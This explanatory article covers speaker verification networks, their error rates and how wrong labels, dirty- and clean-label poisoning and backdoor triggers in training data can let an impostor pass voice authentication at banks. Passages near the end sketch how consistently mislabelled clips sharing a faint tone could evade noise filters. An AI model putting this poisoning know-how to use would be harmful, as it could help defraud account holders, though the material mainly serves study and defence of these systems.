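# Speaker recognition systems and their vulnerability to data manipulation

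## How a system learns and checks a voiceprint

Speaker recognition systems automatically recognise people by their voices, whatever words they say, while speech recognition systems turn speech into text. Voices differ partly because of anatomy, such as the size and shape of the throat and mouth, and partly because of learned habits of pitch, pace and pronunciation. Smart speakers use speaker recognition to tell members of a household apart, and call centres and banks use it to verify customers' identities over the telephone. *MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists HSBC, Chase Bank and Navy Federal Credit Union among the users.

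Speaker recognition has two main tasks. Speaker identification means deciding which of a fixed set of known speakers is talking. Speaker verification means deciding whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. A telephone bank needs verification, since the caller first gives a name or account number and the system only has to accept or reject that claim. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* that identification in its basic form cannot reject anyone, so even a stranger is given the name of somebody in the set.

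The tasks also differ in whether the system was trained on the voices of the people it has to recognise. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes identification as a task in which every speaker to be recognised is already in the training data. In verification, the speaker is usually absent from it. A bank, for example, takes a neural network trained on thousands of strangers and applies it to its own customers, rather than building a new one each time someone opens an account.

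Verification has three stages. During training, a network learns from a large collection of labelled recordings how to turn speech into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists from other recordings of the same speaker. During enrolment, a new user records a few sentences and the system stores a voiceprint, usually the average of their embeddings. At verification, the system computes an embedding from the caller's speech and compares it with the stored voiceprint. Some systems require a fixed phrase at enrolment and verification. Others, including most of the networks described below, accept any words.

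### From a recording to an embedding

A three-second recording at 16,000 samples per second is a list of 48,000 numbers, most of which depend on the words, the room and the microphone. The system first cuts the recording into short frames. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) uses 25-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap and three seconds yield 298 of them. The sound of a voice hardly changes within a frame, so a single description of its spectrum is enough.

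That description consists of spectral features. Software measures the frame's energy in each of several dozen frequency bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. Some systems use the logarithms of these energies directly. Others transform them further into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe the overall shape of the spectrum. Desplanques and colleagues take 80 such coefficients per frame, so the recording becomes a table of 298 rows and 80 columns. They then subtract each column's average, which removes some of the constant effect of the microphone or telephone line.

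The neural network takes this table as input. In the x-vector design, which most later systems followed, the first layers combine each frame with its neighbours. *Margin Matters* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical version in which the first layer processes five frames at a time, and after the third layer each position draws on 15 frames, or about 165 milliseconds of speech. After five layers the network has 1,500 numbers for every position in time.

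There is still one row per frame, so a longer recording has more rows. The x-vector network pools these rows into a fixed size by taking the mean and standard deviation of each of the 1,500 columns over the whole recording. Another layer reduces the resulting 3,000 numbers to an embedding of 512. Pooling discards the order of the sounds but keeps a summary of how the voice behaves on average and how much it varies.

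ECAPA-TDNN, the network of Desplanques and colleagues, refines the pooling. It computes a weight $\alpha_{t,c}$ for each frame $t$ and each column, or channel, $c$, and then takes weighted statistics of the values $h_{t,c}$:

$$\tilde\mu_c=\sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c},\qquad \tilde\sigma_c=\sqrt{\sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c}^2-\tilde\mu_c^2}$$

Each channel has its own set of weights, which add up to one, so one channel can draw mainly on vowels and another on consonants. The network also rescales its channels according to properties of the whole recording, which makes up for the narrow window of the early layers. Removing this rescaling raised the smaller model's error rate from 1.01% to 1.27%, the largest effect of any change tested. The final embedding has 192 numbers.

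RawNet3, described by Jung, Kim and colleagues (2022) in *Pushing the limits of raw waveform speaker recognition*, learns its own frequency filters from the waveform instead of using fixed spectral features. The rest of the network mostly resembles ECAPA-TDNN, and its accuracy is similar, with an error rate of 0.89% against 0.87% for the larger ECAPA-TDNN. The three designs are alike in the respect that matters for data manipulation, because each network uses the recordings and their labels, rather than rules written by people, to learn what makes a voice distinctive.

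### What training rewards

Before training, the embeddings are arbitrary. Training adjusts the network in many small steps, each of which slightly lowers the value of a loss function, a formula whose value is small when the embeddings lie where they should. Two families of loss function are most common.

The first treats training as speaker identification. The network receives an extra final layer with one direction, or weight vector, for each speaker in the training set. For a recording by speaker $y$, let $\theta_j$ be the angle between its embedding and the direction of speaker $j$. The most common loss of this family, additive angular margin softmax (AAM-softmax, also known as ArcFace), is, for one recording:

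$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale and $m$ is the margin, an angle added to the distance from the correct speaker. The fraction approaches one, and the loss approaches zero, when the embedding points in its own speaker's direction and away from all the others.

Suppose there are only two speakers, and an embedding lies 40 degrees from its own speaker's direction and 50 degrees from the other's. With $s=30$ and no margin, the loss is only 0.02 because the embedding is already nearer to the correct speaker, so training barely moves it. With a margin of 0.2 radians, about 11.5 degrees, the formula treats the embedding as though it lay 51.5 degrees from its own speaker. The loss rises to 1.03, and training keeps moving the embedding towards its own speaker's direction until it is nearer by a clear distance.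 In the experiments of Xiang and colleagues, adding a margin lowered the error rate on new speakers from 3.27% to 2.24%.

The second family does without a fixed direction for each speaker and compares recordings with one another. Its best-known member is the generalised end-to-end loss (GE2E), which Wan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification*, developed at Google. Each training step uses a batch of several speakers with several recordings each, 64 speakers and ten recordings in their case. For every speaker $k$ the system averages the embeddings $e_{km}$ of the $M$ recordings into a centroid, and then scores every embedding in the batch against every centroid:

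$$c_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}e_{km},\qquad S_{ji,k}=w\cos(e_{ji},c_k)+b$$

The numbers $w$ and $b$ are a scale and an offset that the network learns. The loss for recording $i$ of speaker $j$ is then

$$L=-S_{ji,j}+\log\sum_k e^{S_{ji,k}}$$

When the system compares a recording with its own speaker's centroid, it leaves that recording out of the average so that the embedding isn't partly matched against itself. This comparison prepares the system for verification, because it builds the centroid exactly as it builds a voiceprint.

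Both formulas train the system to raise a recording's score for its own speaker and lower its scores for other speakers. In the GE2E loss, speaker $k$'s share of the sum is $p_k = e^{S_{ji,k}}/\sum_l e^{S_{ji,l}}$. The slope of the loss with respect to the score for the recording's own speaker is $p_j-1$, which is negative, so a step that lowers the loss raises that score. For any other speaker the slope is $p_k$, which is positive, so the same step lowers the score, most strongly for the wrong speaker who is currently most similar. The same reasoning applies to AAM-softmax, with learned directions in place of the centroids. Over a million recordings, these steps gather each person's embeddings into a tight group and spread the groups apart.

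Which family works better depends on the comparison. Wan and colleagues trained on about 36 million recordings from 18,000 people and got an error rate of 3.55% with GE2E and 4.06% with ordinary classification, but they did not test a margin. In *Exploring Binary Classification Loss for Speaker Verification*, Han, Chen and Qian (2023) trained one network design on public data in three ways. The error rate was 1.36% with a close relative of GE2E, 1.32% with ordinary classification and 0.86% with AAM-softmax, which is classification with a margin. The margin seems to have mattered more than the family, and AAM-softmax has become a standard choice.

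A network trained to name 6,000 particular people can also help recognize a stranger. Jung and colleagues, like everyone who uses the classification approach, remove the final layer, which names the training speakers, once training is done and keep only the part that produces embeddings. To separate thousands of voices across different rooms and sentences, that part has to respond to properties in which human voices generally differ, and a new voice has those properties too. The embeddings of a new customer's recordings are therefore close together, in a region that may contain no training speakers.

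Systems trained on one set of speakers have been found to work on new speakers too, though nothing guarantees this. Han and colleagues describe the mismatch between training on a closed set and testing on new people as a persistent cause of errors. Still, the evidence is good, because the low error rates in this field are measured on people who were not in the training data. The usual training collection, VoxCeleb2, has about 1.09 million clips from 5,994 speakers in its main part, and none of those speakers appears in VoxCeleb1, the usual test collection.

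Labels are important because they alone determine which direction or centroid a recording moves towards during training. If a clip of one person is labelled with another's name, training pulls the two people's voices together as strongly as it would a correctly labelled pair.

### Two callers and a threshold

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how verification works. Suppose Anna enrols by speaking two sentences, whose embeddings are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.60, 0.80). Her voiceprint is their average, (0.78, 0.54).

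Later two people call and claim to be Anna. One is Anna herself, whose speech now gives the embedding (1, 0). The other is Ben, with (0, 1). The system scores each call by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, from −1 to 1:

$$\cos(x,v)=\frac{x\cdot v}{\|x\|\,\|v\|}$$

The voiceprint $v$ has length 0.949. Anna's score is 0.78 / 0.949 = 0.82, and Ben's is 0.54 / 0.949 = 0.57. With a threshold of 0.70, the system accepts Anna and rejects Ben. It would accept both at 0.50 and reject both at 0.90.

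One pair of calls cannot show how often this goes wrong. Imagine ten genuine calls with scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.87, 0.84, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.63, and ten calls by impostors with scores of 0.76, 0.57, 0.52, 0.41, 0.33, 0.24, 0.12, 0.05, −0.08 and −0.21. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Genuine calls rejected | Impostor calls accepted |
|---|---|---|
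| 0.50 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.80 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

*Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) uses the usual definitions of three error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor trials that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine trials that it rejects. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. In the example, that threshold is 0.70 and the equal error rate is 10%.

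The equal error rate is a single number that does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold, and lower is better. It is not the smallest error the system can achieve, as the row for 0.60 shows. Some papers compute it differently. In *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) choose the threshold that minimises the sum of the two rates and define the equal error rate as their average. By that definition the calls above give 5%, half the usual figure. Results within such a paper can still be compared with each other, but comparing them with results from other papers needs care.

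Each network needs its own threshold. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) reports that accepting 2% of impostors required a threshold of 0.475 for ECAPA-TDNN and 0.613 for the newer ReDimNet2. Even a well-chosen threshold becomes less reliable over time, because voices and recording conditions change. In the same tests, with the earliest recording as the voiceprint, ReDimNet2 rejected 5.2% of genuine recordings made within a day and 13.0% of those made a year or more later.

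### Why a bank would be stricter

The equal error rate gives false rejections and false acceptances the same weight, but for a bank a false acceptance is much worse. A customer who is wrongly rejected has to answer a security question or speak to an employee, while an impostor who is wrongly accepted may reach the account. An impostor can also try many accounts. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, someone who tries a hundred accounts with an ordinary voice can expect to get into one. At 0.01%, the same person would need about 10,000 attempts.

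A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tightened the permitted rate of false matches for biometrics in general from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

A stricter threshold rejects more genuine speakers, and *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) reports how many. A network of moderate size, trained with AAM-softmax, rejected 13.4% of genuine trials when the threshold admitted one impostor in 1,000, and 27.9% when it admitted one in 10,000. The test was deliberately hard, because the impostor always had the same gender and nationality as the person they claimed to be. Random impostors would be easier to reject, so a bank could probably reach the same security while rejecting fewer genuine customers. But if a fraudster picked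 victims with similar voices, the bank would face conditions closer to those of the test.

Accuracy has improved a great deal. The standard benchmark, VoxCeleb1, holds more than 100,000 clips of 1,251 celebrities from YouTube videos, and most papers report the equal error rate on its original list of test pairs. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) gives a rate of 8.8% on that list for the i-vector, an older statistical method. ECAPA-TDNN lowered the rate to 0.87% in 2020. *ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026) reports 0.29% for a compact network trained only on VoxCeleb2. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (2025) reports 0.12% for a much larger model, trained first on unlabelled speech and then on a wider collection of speakers. On a list of 37,611 pairs, 0.12% is about 45 wrong decisions, few enough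 that errors in VoxCeleb's own labels matter.

A telephone service may have a higher error rate than such numbers suggest. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran the public ReDimNet2 network on four-second excerpts and got an error rate of 1.60%, compared with 0.29% on full recordings, though they do not attribute the whole gap to the shorter clips. Further training on seven collections lowered the rate to 0.35%, but it was 1.99% when they put the test recordings through 26 kinds of filtering, noise and compression. They say that a rate below 1% on VoxCeleb1 does not prove reliability elsewhere. The clearest warning comes from *OpenSVBench* (2026), which compared 18 systems under many conditions. The average equal error rate was 27.4% when the two recordings came from different genres of speech, and 24.8% in the tests of accent and dialect.

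Results like these give operators a good reason to keep training their systems and to collect more speech, from more kinds of speakers and over more kinds of telephone lines. This leads them to take in data from outside sources.

### Four places where data can go wrong

The decision about Anna's call also depends on data that other people gathered and labelled earlier. An attacker or a careless supplier can alter this data at four points.

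The network is first trained on a dataset too large for anyone to check by ear. Kamel and colleagues note the growing reliance on web scraping and outside suppliers for this data. A change to it affects the embeddings of everyone who later enrols in any service that uses the network.

Manipulated data can also enter during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished network on a smaller set of data. A provider may take a public network and adapt it to its customers' language or accents. Guo and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a dataset that meets such a need and waits for a provider to use it. The attacker can instead publish a network that has already been manipulated, in which case the provider may never see the manipulated data.

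A voiceprint can be wrong from enrolment even if the network is sound. In Anna's example, suppose someone replaces her second enrolment recording with one of Ben's, whose embedding is (0, 1). The average is now (0.48, 0.64). Ben's next call scores 0.80 and Anna's scores 0.60, so with the threshold at 0.70 the system accepts Ben and rejects Anna. Other accounts are unaffected. The effect is exaggerated in two dimensions, but the mechanism is the same in 192.

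The fourth point, liveness detection, lies outside speaker recognition proper. Many services add it as a separate check that a voice comes from a person speaking now and not from a replayed or synthetic recording. Cheap voice cloning has made this concern more pressing. The detector is usually also a network trained on examples of genuine and fake speech. Kamel and colleagues mention the obvious manipulation, labeling fake samples as genuine. A detector trained on those samples may let similar fakes through, although a fake must still match the voiceprint.

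Label noise refers to training recordings attributed to the wrong speaker, often by accident. Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data, and it takes two forms. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker changes the recording and gives it a false label, so a careful listener could notice that the two do not match. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the sound and keeps the correct label, which makes the manipulation harder to find.

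Kamel and colleagues express the attacker's problem as one optimisation inside another. The attacker chooses a poisoned set $D_p$ to add to the clean set $D_c$:

$$\max_{D_p}\;A(\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_p}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y),\qquad |D_p|\le\epsilon\,|D_c|$$

The inner part is ordinary training, in which the operator finds the network settings $\theta^*$ that minimise the loss on all the data, unaware that some of the data are poisoned. The outer part is the attacker's goal $A$, which depends on the trained network. The attacker does not alter the training procedure itself. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the poisoned set small relative to the clean one.

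Poisoning can make a system worse overall, or it can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a tone, a click or a particular piece of speech. The network is trained repeatedly on recordings that contain the trigger and carry the target speaker's label, so the pull described above draws recordings with the trigger towards that speaker. The system still handles recordings without the trigger normally, so ordinary tests find little wrong.

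In identification, an attacker can attach a trigger directly to the target's label, because that label is in the training data. Verification is harder to attack because the victim enrols after training and so has no label to use. Zhai and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both address this problem, and their solutions rely on a new voiceprint being likely to lie near some voices from the training set.

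Researchers judge a backdoor by how often it works and how well it hides. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. In identification, an attempt is usually one recording with the trigger, and it succeeds if the network names the target speaker. In verification, an attempt succeeds if the system accepts an impostor as the enrolled victim. To measure how well the backdoor hides, researchers use benign accuracy, which is the poisoned model's accuracy on recordings without a trigger. For verification, Fortier and colleagues instead use the equal error rate on such recordings. The closer either figure is to that of a clean model, the less reason an operator has to suspect an attack.

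Three details can change what these figures mean. The poisoning rate, the share of training data that has been manipulated, depends on which data one counts. An attacker who alters a fifth of the clips of 60 speakers, in a collection of 6,000 speakers with equally many clips, has poisoned 20% of the chosen speakers' clips and 0.2% of the collection. The number of tries also matters. Zhai and colleagues play a series of triggers and count a success if any one passes, but a service that locks an account after a few failures might not allow that many tries. The attack success rate in verification also depends on the threshold. Fortier and colleagues measure it at the equal-error-rate threshold. A bank with a stricter threshold would reject at least as many of the same attempts, and possibly far more.

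All of this differs from an attack that alters only the audio presented at login. A fraudster can replay a recording of the customer, synthesise the customer's voice, or add faint noise computed to shift the embedding. In each case the network, the voiceprint and the threshold remain as the operator intended. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as the OECD summarises it, lists evasion, which means misleading a finished model with altered input, separately from poisoning. A backdoor involves both stages, because someone has to play the trigger at login, but the trigger works only because of the earlier poisoning.

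## Wrong speaker labels in VoxCeleb training data

Speaker datasets contain wrong labels even when nobody has attacked them. The damage from these accidental errors is a baseline for judging deliberate poisoning. VoxCeleb is a good dataset for measuring that damage because many researchers train on the same clips and some have added label errors at known rates.

### Collecting celebrity voices from YouTube

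Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017) built the first VoxCeleb collection using no human annotators. They started from a list of 2,622 well-known people and downloaded the top 50 YouTube results for each name plus the word "interview". Software tracked every face in the videos. One network compared mouth movements with the sound to check whether a visible face was speaking, and another checked whether the face belonged to the celebrity. A clip that passed both checks received the celebrity's name as its label. Neither check compared the voice with other recordings of the same person.

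The strict thresholds allowed almost no false matches on separate benchmark data, but they missed 39% of the faces that were speaking and 27% of the faces that belonged to the person. Nagrani and colleagues concluded that the dataset had few labelling errors, though YouTube search results may be messier than benchmark data.

For the larger collection, described in *VoxCeleb2*, Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018) started with more than 9,000 names and took 100 videos for each. They intended the data mainly for training, so they loosened the thresholds to discard fewer videos. They checked what they call a significant subset by hand and found very few errors, but they don't report an error rate.

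Huh, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge*, reviewed a series of competitions whose test clips came from the same kind of process as the training data, followed by a manual check. They examined the 232 test pairs that all the leading systems of 2022 and 2023 got wrong. Sixteen of these pairs were labelled as the same speaker, and 12 of those labels were wrong. Four of the errors came from people who shared a name, and the other eight came from siblings who appeared in videos titled with their famous relative's name.

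Twelve errors are only 0.006% of the 208,008 pairs, but they are about 0.14% of the roughly 8,300 pairs (about 4% of the total) that were supposed to match. The 0.14% is a minimum, because Huh and colleagues looked only at pairs that every leading system missed. The VoxCeleb2 training clips never had a complete manual check.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Attention Module based Speaker Verification with Iterative noisy label detection*, searched the VoxCeleb training clips for wrong speaker labels. In one example they show, a single label covers several people's faces, some from the same video. To find such cases automatically, they trained a network on all the data and compared each clip's embedding with the average embedding from the same speaker's other videos. They discarded clips with a cosine similarity below 0.4, trained again, and repeated the search with a threshold of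 0.5. The two rounds removed 17,697 and 10,646 clips, together 2.6% of the collection, and the equal error rate fell from 0.73% to 0.67%.

The figure of 2.6% depends on the thresholds, since the first round alone would have given 1.6%. An unusual recording of the right person can fall below a threshold, and a recording of a similar-sounding sibling can stay above it. Still, Shen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *CEC*, report a consistent figure from a different method, so a few per cent is a reasonable guess for the share of wrong labels.

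Wrong speaker labels may be more common in other collections. *TidyVoice* (2026) examined Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, and compared the recordings of contributors who appeared in more than one language. For 433 of these 4,907 contributors, about 9%, the recordings in different languages probably came from different people. That estimate also relies on a similarity score, which can drop when the same speaker changes language.

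### Errors added at known rates

To measure the damage, Fang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training for Speaker Verification against Noisy Labels*, picked clips at random and gave each one the name of another random speaker in the dataset. They trained the same network on each version, using a close relative of AAM-softmax, first in the ordinary way and then with a repair method called OR-Gate. The equal error rates on the original VoxCeleb1 test list were:

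| Share of labels changed | VoxCeleb1, ordinary | VoxCeleb1, OR-Gate | VoxCeleb2, ordinary | VoxCeleb2, OR-Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.36% | 4.08% | 1.69% | 1.64% |
| 5% | 5.30% | 4.07% | 1.72% | 1.65% |
| 10% | 6.24% | 4.22% | 1.90% | 1.62% |
| 20% | 7.99% | 4.28% | 2.21% | 1.67% |
| 30% | 9.78% | 4.41% | 2.88% | 1.72% |
| 50% | 14.39% | 5.53% | 4.32% | 1.97% |

Wrong labels did much less harm in the larger dataset. Changing 5% of the labels raised the error rate by about a fifth with VoxCeleb1, which has 148,642 training clips, but by only 2% with VoxCeleb2, which has seven times as many. A network trained on VoxCeleb2 with half the labels wrong was as good as one trained on VoxCeleb1 with none changed.

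Pham, Li and Whitehill (2020), in *How Does Label Noise Affect the Quality of Speaker Embeddings?*, suggested that highly accurate labels may not be necessary. They trained on 38,707 videos by book reviewers, treating each video as a separate speaker, and got an error rate of 4.37% on another test set. Training on only the 8,450 videos that were certain to show different people gave 5.65%. They then damaged VoxCeleb2 in several ways and trained mainly with the GE2E loss. Shuffling 10% or 20% of the labels hardly affected the error rate, but shuffling 50% raised it considerably. Splitting one speaker into several, merging several into one, or mixing a second voice into each clip did serious harm only at extreme levels.

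These results fit those of Fang and colleagues better than they appear to. Pham and colleagues' network had an error rate of 10.9% even with correct labels, so an increase of half a percentage point, which Fang and colleagues measured at 20% noise, would be hard to notice. For Fang and colleagues' more accurate network, that increase meant 31% more errors. Pham and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment on NIST recordings in which shuffling 10 to 20% of the labels did major damage. They suggest that those data had fewer and less varied recordings per speaker, and that enrolment from a single recording increased the damage.

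All of these label swaps stay within the dataset, so that a clip of Ben carries Anna's name and Ben is himself one of the training speakers. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Inconsistency Ranking-based Noisy Label Detection for High-quality Data*, compared this with contamination from outside. They kept a label but replaced its clip with one of somebody who was not among the training speakers. The equal error rates, again on VoxCeleb1, were:

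| Loss | No errors | 20% swapped | 20% outsiders | 50% swapped | 50% outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax without a margin | 9.56% | 13.09% | 25.96% | 25.00% | 39.12% |
| AAM-softmax | 8.89% | 9.65% | 11.58% | 14.02% | 16.92% |
| AAM-softmax with sub-centres | 7.33% | 8.56% | 8.55% | 12.91% | 13.51% |
| GE2E | 8.52% | 10.40% | 11.34% | 11.28% | 14.38% |

The rates are high because Yuan and colleagues used a small network and trained each model for only about 90 minutes, so only comparisons within the table mean much. Outsiders did more harm in nearly every case. A likely reason is that Ben's correctly labelled clips still train the network to place his voice correctly, whereas an outsider has no correctly labelled clips in the data. Swapped labels therefore somewhat understate the harm from real labelling mistakes, since a celebrity's sibling or namesake will usually be an outsider.

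Shen and colleagues also point out that when such experiments keep the total number of examples fixed, every added error removes a correct example, and either change may cause the damage. They therefore kept all 162,901 clips of 2,000 VoxCeleb2 speakers and added clips of the remaining speakers under wrong names, up to 50% of the original number, or a third of the enlarged set. For these tests, they give exact error rates only for a 5% addition, where the rate was 3.11% with ordinary training and 2.58% with their repair method. On all of VoxCeleb2, with only its existing label errors, the rates were 1.07% and 1.01%.

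### Why a strict loss suffers more

Han and colleagues changed 30% of VoxCeleb2's labels at random and compared two loss functions, AAM-softmax and SphereFace2, the second of which was developed for face recognition. On the original test list, the error rate rose from 1.06% to 2.01% with AAM-softmax and from 1.03% to 1.64% with SphereFace2. When both speakers in each pair had the same gender and nationality, it rose from 2.09% to 3.74% with AAM-softmax and from 1.91% to 2.93% with SphereFace2.

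A wrong label can strongly affect training with AAM-softmax. Suppose a clip of Ben lies 20 degrees from his direction and 80 degrees from Anna's, with the scale of 30 and margin of 0.2 used earlier. With the correct label, the loss is practically zero, so the clip has practically no effect on the network. If the clip is labelled as Anna's, the loss rises to about 29. Each training step then pulls the clip towards Anna's direction and away from Ben's almost as hard as the formula allows, until it is closer to Anna's than to anyone else's by the full margin.

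SphereFace2 trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of the 5,994 speakers, and each classifier only has to determine whether the similarity is above or below a common boundary. Ben's mislabelled clip trains Anna's classifier and his own incorrectly, but the other 5,992 are still correctly trained to reject it. AAM-softmax instead requires every other speaker's similarity to be lower than Anna's, so all the comparisons depend on the wrong name. Han and colleagues explain their result this way, as an effect of weaker supervision, but they did not test the explanation separately.

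Softmax without a margin degraded far more in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, so the margin itself does not seem to be the cause. Their results with sub-centres fit the idea that a looser requirement helps. Sub-centres give every speaker several directions, and a clip has to be near only one of them, so wrongly labelled clips can gather around a spare direction without affecting the main one. This version had the lowest error rate in most of their tests.

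### Learning the correct labels first

A network with enough parameters eventually fits both correct and wrong labels. It usually fits the correct ones first, and most methods for repairing wrong labels depend on this order.

Suppose Ben has 200 clips and 40 of them carry random wrong names. The 160 correct clips share the qualities of his voice and all train the network to map it to one direction, so their effects add up. The 40 wrong clips train the network to map the same voice to the directions of about 40 different people, so their effects largely cancel. After a few passes through the data (epochs), the network places most of Ben's clips near his direction, including many with the wrong name. By then the correct clips have a loss near zero, so the wrong clips, whose loss is still large, begin to dominate the training steps. The network then learns accidental details of each wrong clip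 that let it reproduce the wrong name.

OR-Gate uses the interval before this happens. Fang and colleagues train on every clip for four or five epochs. After that, they keep a clip in training only if its label has ranked among the network's most likely speakers in at least one earlier epoch. The cutoff is the top 90 of 1,211 speakers for VoxCeleb1 and the top 400 of 5,994 for VoxCeleb2. Excluded clips still pass through the network and can return if a later prediction matches their label.

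With 30% of VoxCeleb1's labels changed, OR-Gate's final selection kept 99.3% of the correctly labelled clips and only about 490 of the 44,600 mislabelled ones. The error rate was 4.41%, almost the same as for ordinary training on unchanged labels. Without the early epochs, the error rate was 13.05%, worse than with no repair at all, because a network that has not yet learned anything cannot distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

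Shen and colleagues count how often the network's prediction disagrees with a clip's label over 150 epochs, and remove the clip after more than 25 disagreements in a row or more than 95 in total. Their method also introduces difficult clips gradually. With 5% of outsiders added, it found 99.5% of the wrong labels. Permanently removing clips did little to improve accuracy. On the original test list, the error rate was 2.53% with the gradual ordering alone and 2.58% with the full method. The full method did slightly better on two larger lists.

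After training, Yuan and colleagues rank the clips by their distance from the average for their label, or by the network's lack of confidence in the label. They then remove as many of the worst-ranked clips as there are wrong labels, a number they know but a real operator would have to estimate. When half the clips had been replaced with clips from outside speakers, removing clips by distance and retraining cut the error rate from 13.51% to 8.80%. When three quarters of the labels had been swapped, the same procedure raised it from 24.50% to 36.60%, presumably because an average made mostly of other people's clips does not represent any one speaker.

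### Correct recordings that look wrong

A clip may not seem to match its label, either because the label is wrong or because the person sounds unusual. When Shen and colleagues listened to correctly labelled clips that their method had rejected, they found crying, laughing, screaming and whispering. A system trained without such speech is likely to be worse at recognising a customer who calls in distress or has to speak quietly.

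Fang and colleagues found that strict filtering raised the error rate when no labels had been changed. Keeping only clips whose label matched the network's single most likely speaker gave an error rate of 5.21% on VoxCeleb1, compared with 4.36% for ordinary training. With no added errors to remove, the filter mostly discarded difficult but useful speech. Keeping clips whose label was among the network's 90 most likely speakers lowered the rate to 4.08%. Even with these unchanged labels, this looser filter discarded 1.1% of VoxCeleb2, or about 12,000 clips. Fang and colleagues count all of these clips as correctly labeled, but some may be labeling errors already in VoxCeleb2.

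Newer collections still clean their data by similarity. *VieSpeaker* (2026), a Vietnamese dataset of 4,715 speakers, removes clips whose similarity to the speaker's average is an outlier. *VoxVietnam* (2025) uses the harmonic mean of the distance between voices and the distance between faces, which is low if either distance is low. If the face matches, a clip of the speaker screaming is therefore more likely to be kept than it would be if the filter used only the voice.

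Another option is to keep a suspect clip but change how much its label counts in training. *Graph Convolutional Network Based Semi-Supervised Learning on Multi-Speaker Meeting Data* (2022) uses a loss that weights both the label and the network's own prediction, with the balance changing during training. But if the network has attributed an unusual clip to the wrong speaker, the loss can reinforce the mistake.

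### Five per cent in a household

A large dataset can contain many random errors and still be useful for training, but a small one cannot. In *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied smart speakers at Amazon, each of which has to distinguish a few people who may sound alike. They left the main network unchanged and trained a very small extra network for each household. This network turns each embedding into 32 numbers chosen to separate household members from each other and from guests. The system then combines the resulting score with the usual cosine similarity.

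They simulated households of four similar-sounding people from VoxCeleb1, with up to 50 training clips each. The adaptation reduced the equal error rate from 4.41% to 2.29%. They then gave some clips the label of a random member of the same household. The benefit disappeared when about 5% of the labels were wrong, or roughly ten clips per household. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the same share of wrong labels raised the equal error rate for VoxCeleb2 by only 0.03 percentage points.

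Dropout, which blanks out a random part of each embedding during training, made the adaptation much more robust to label errors. With half of each embedding blanked out, the error rate was 1.65% without label errors, and at 10% label error it was still about 17% below the unadapted system's. Dropout kept the small network from relying on a few details that happened to fit the mislabeled clips.

The labels in such a product come largely from the system's predictions of who is speaking. In a test on more than 1,000 real households, Tan and colleagues kept only high-confidence predictions, and adaptation with dropout still reduced the error rate by 49%. But a system's labeling errors are not random. If it confuses two sisters, it may repeatedly put one sister's clips under the other's name, and the simulated errors did not include this pattern.

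### Random and consistent errors

The difference between scattered and repeated errors is much larger in a big dataset. VoxCeleb2 has about 182 clips per speaker. If 30% of all labels change at random, about 55 of Ben's clips get wrong names, spread over 5,993 other people, and the chance that any of them ends up under Anna's name is less than 1%. If someone deliberately labels 50 of Ben's clips as Anna's, only 0.005% of the collection changes, but all 50 pull the same voice towards the same direction. Only Ben's remaining clips counteract them.

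A backdoor trigger removes that last obstacle. If the 50 clips share a faint tone that Ben's other clips lack, the labels no longer contradict one another, and the network can fit them all. The tone is a simple, regular pattern, so a network may learn it as early as it learns a real voice. A filter that treats early-learned labels as correct could then keep the poisoned clips and discard the whispers.

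## Fine-tuning on new languages, emotions and synthetic voices

Accuracy can also fall when every recording is genuine and correctly labelled. Fine-tuning usually helps with the kind of speech in the new data, but it can raise the error rate for other speech.

### Volunteers reading in 81 languages

The TidyVoice dataset is a cleaned version of Mozilla's Common Voice, which groups recordings by contributor account. Because several people sometimes share one account, *TidyVoice* takes one recording from each account as a reference, scores the others against it with an existing network, and discards any with a cosine similarity below 0.4.

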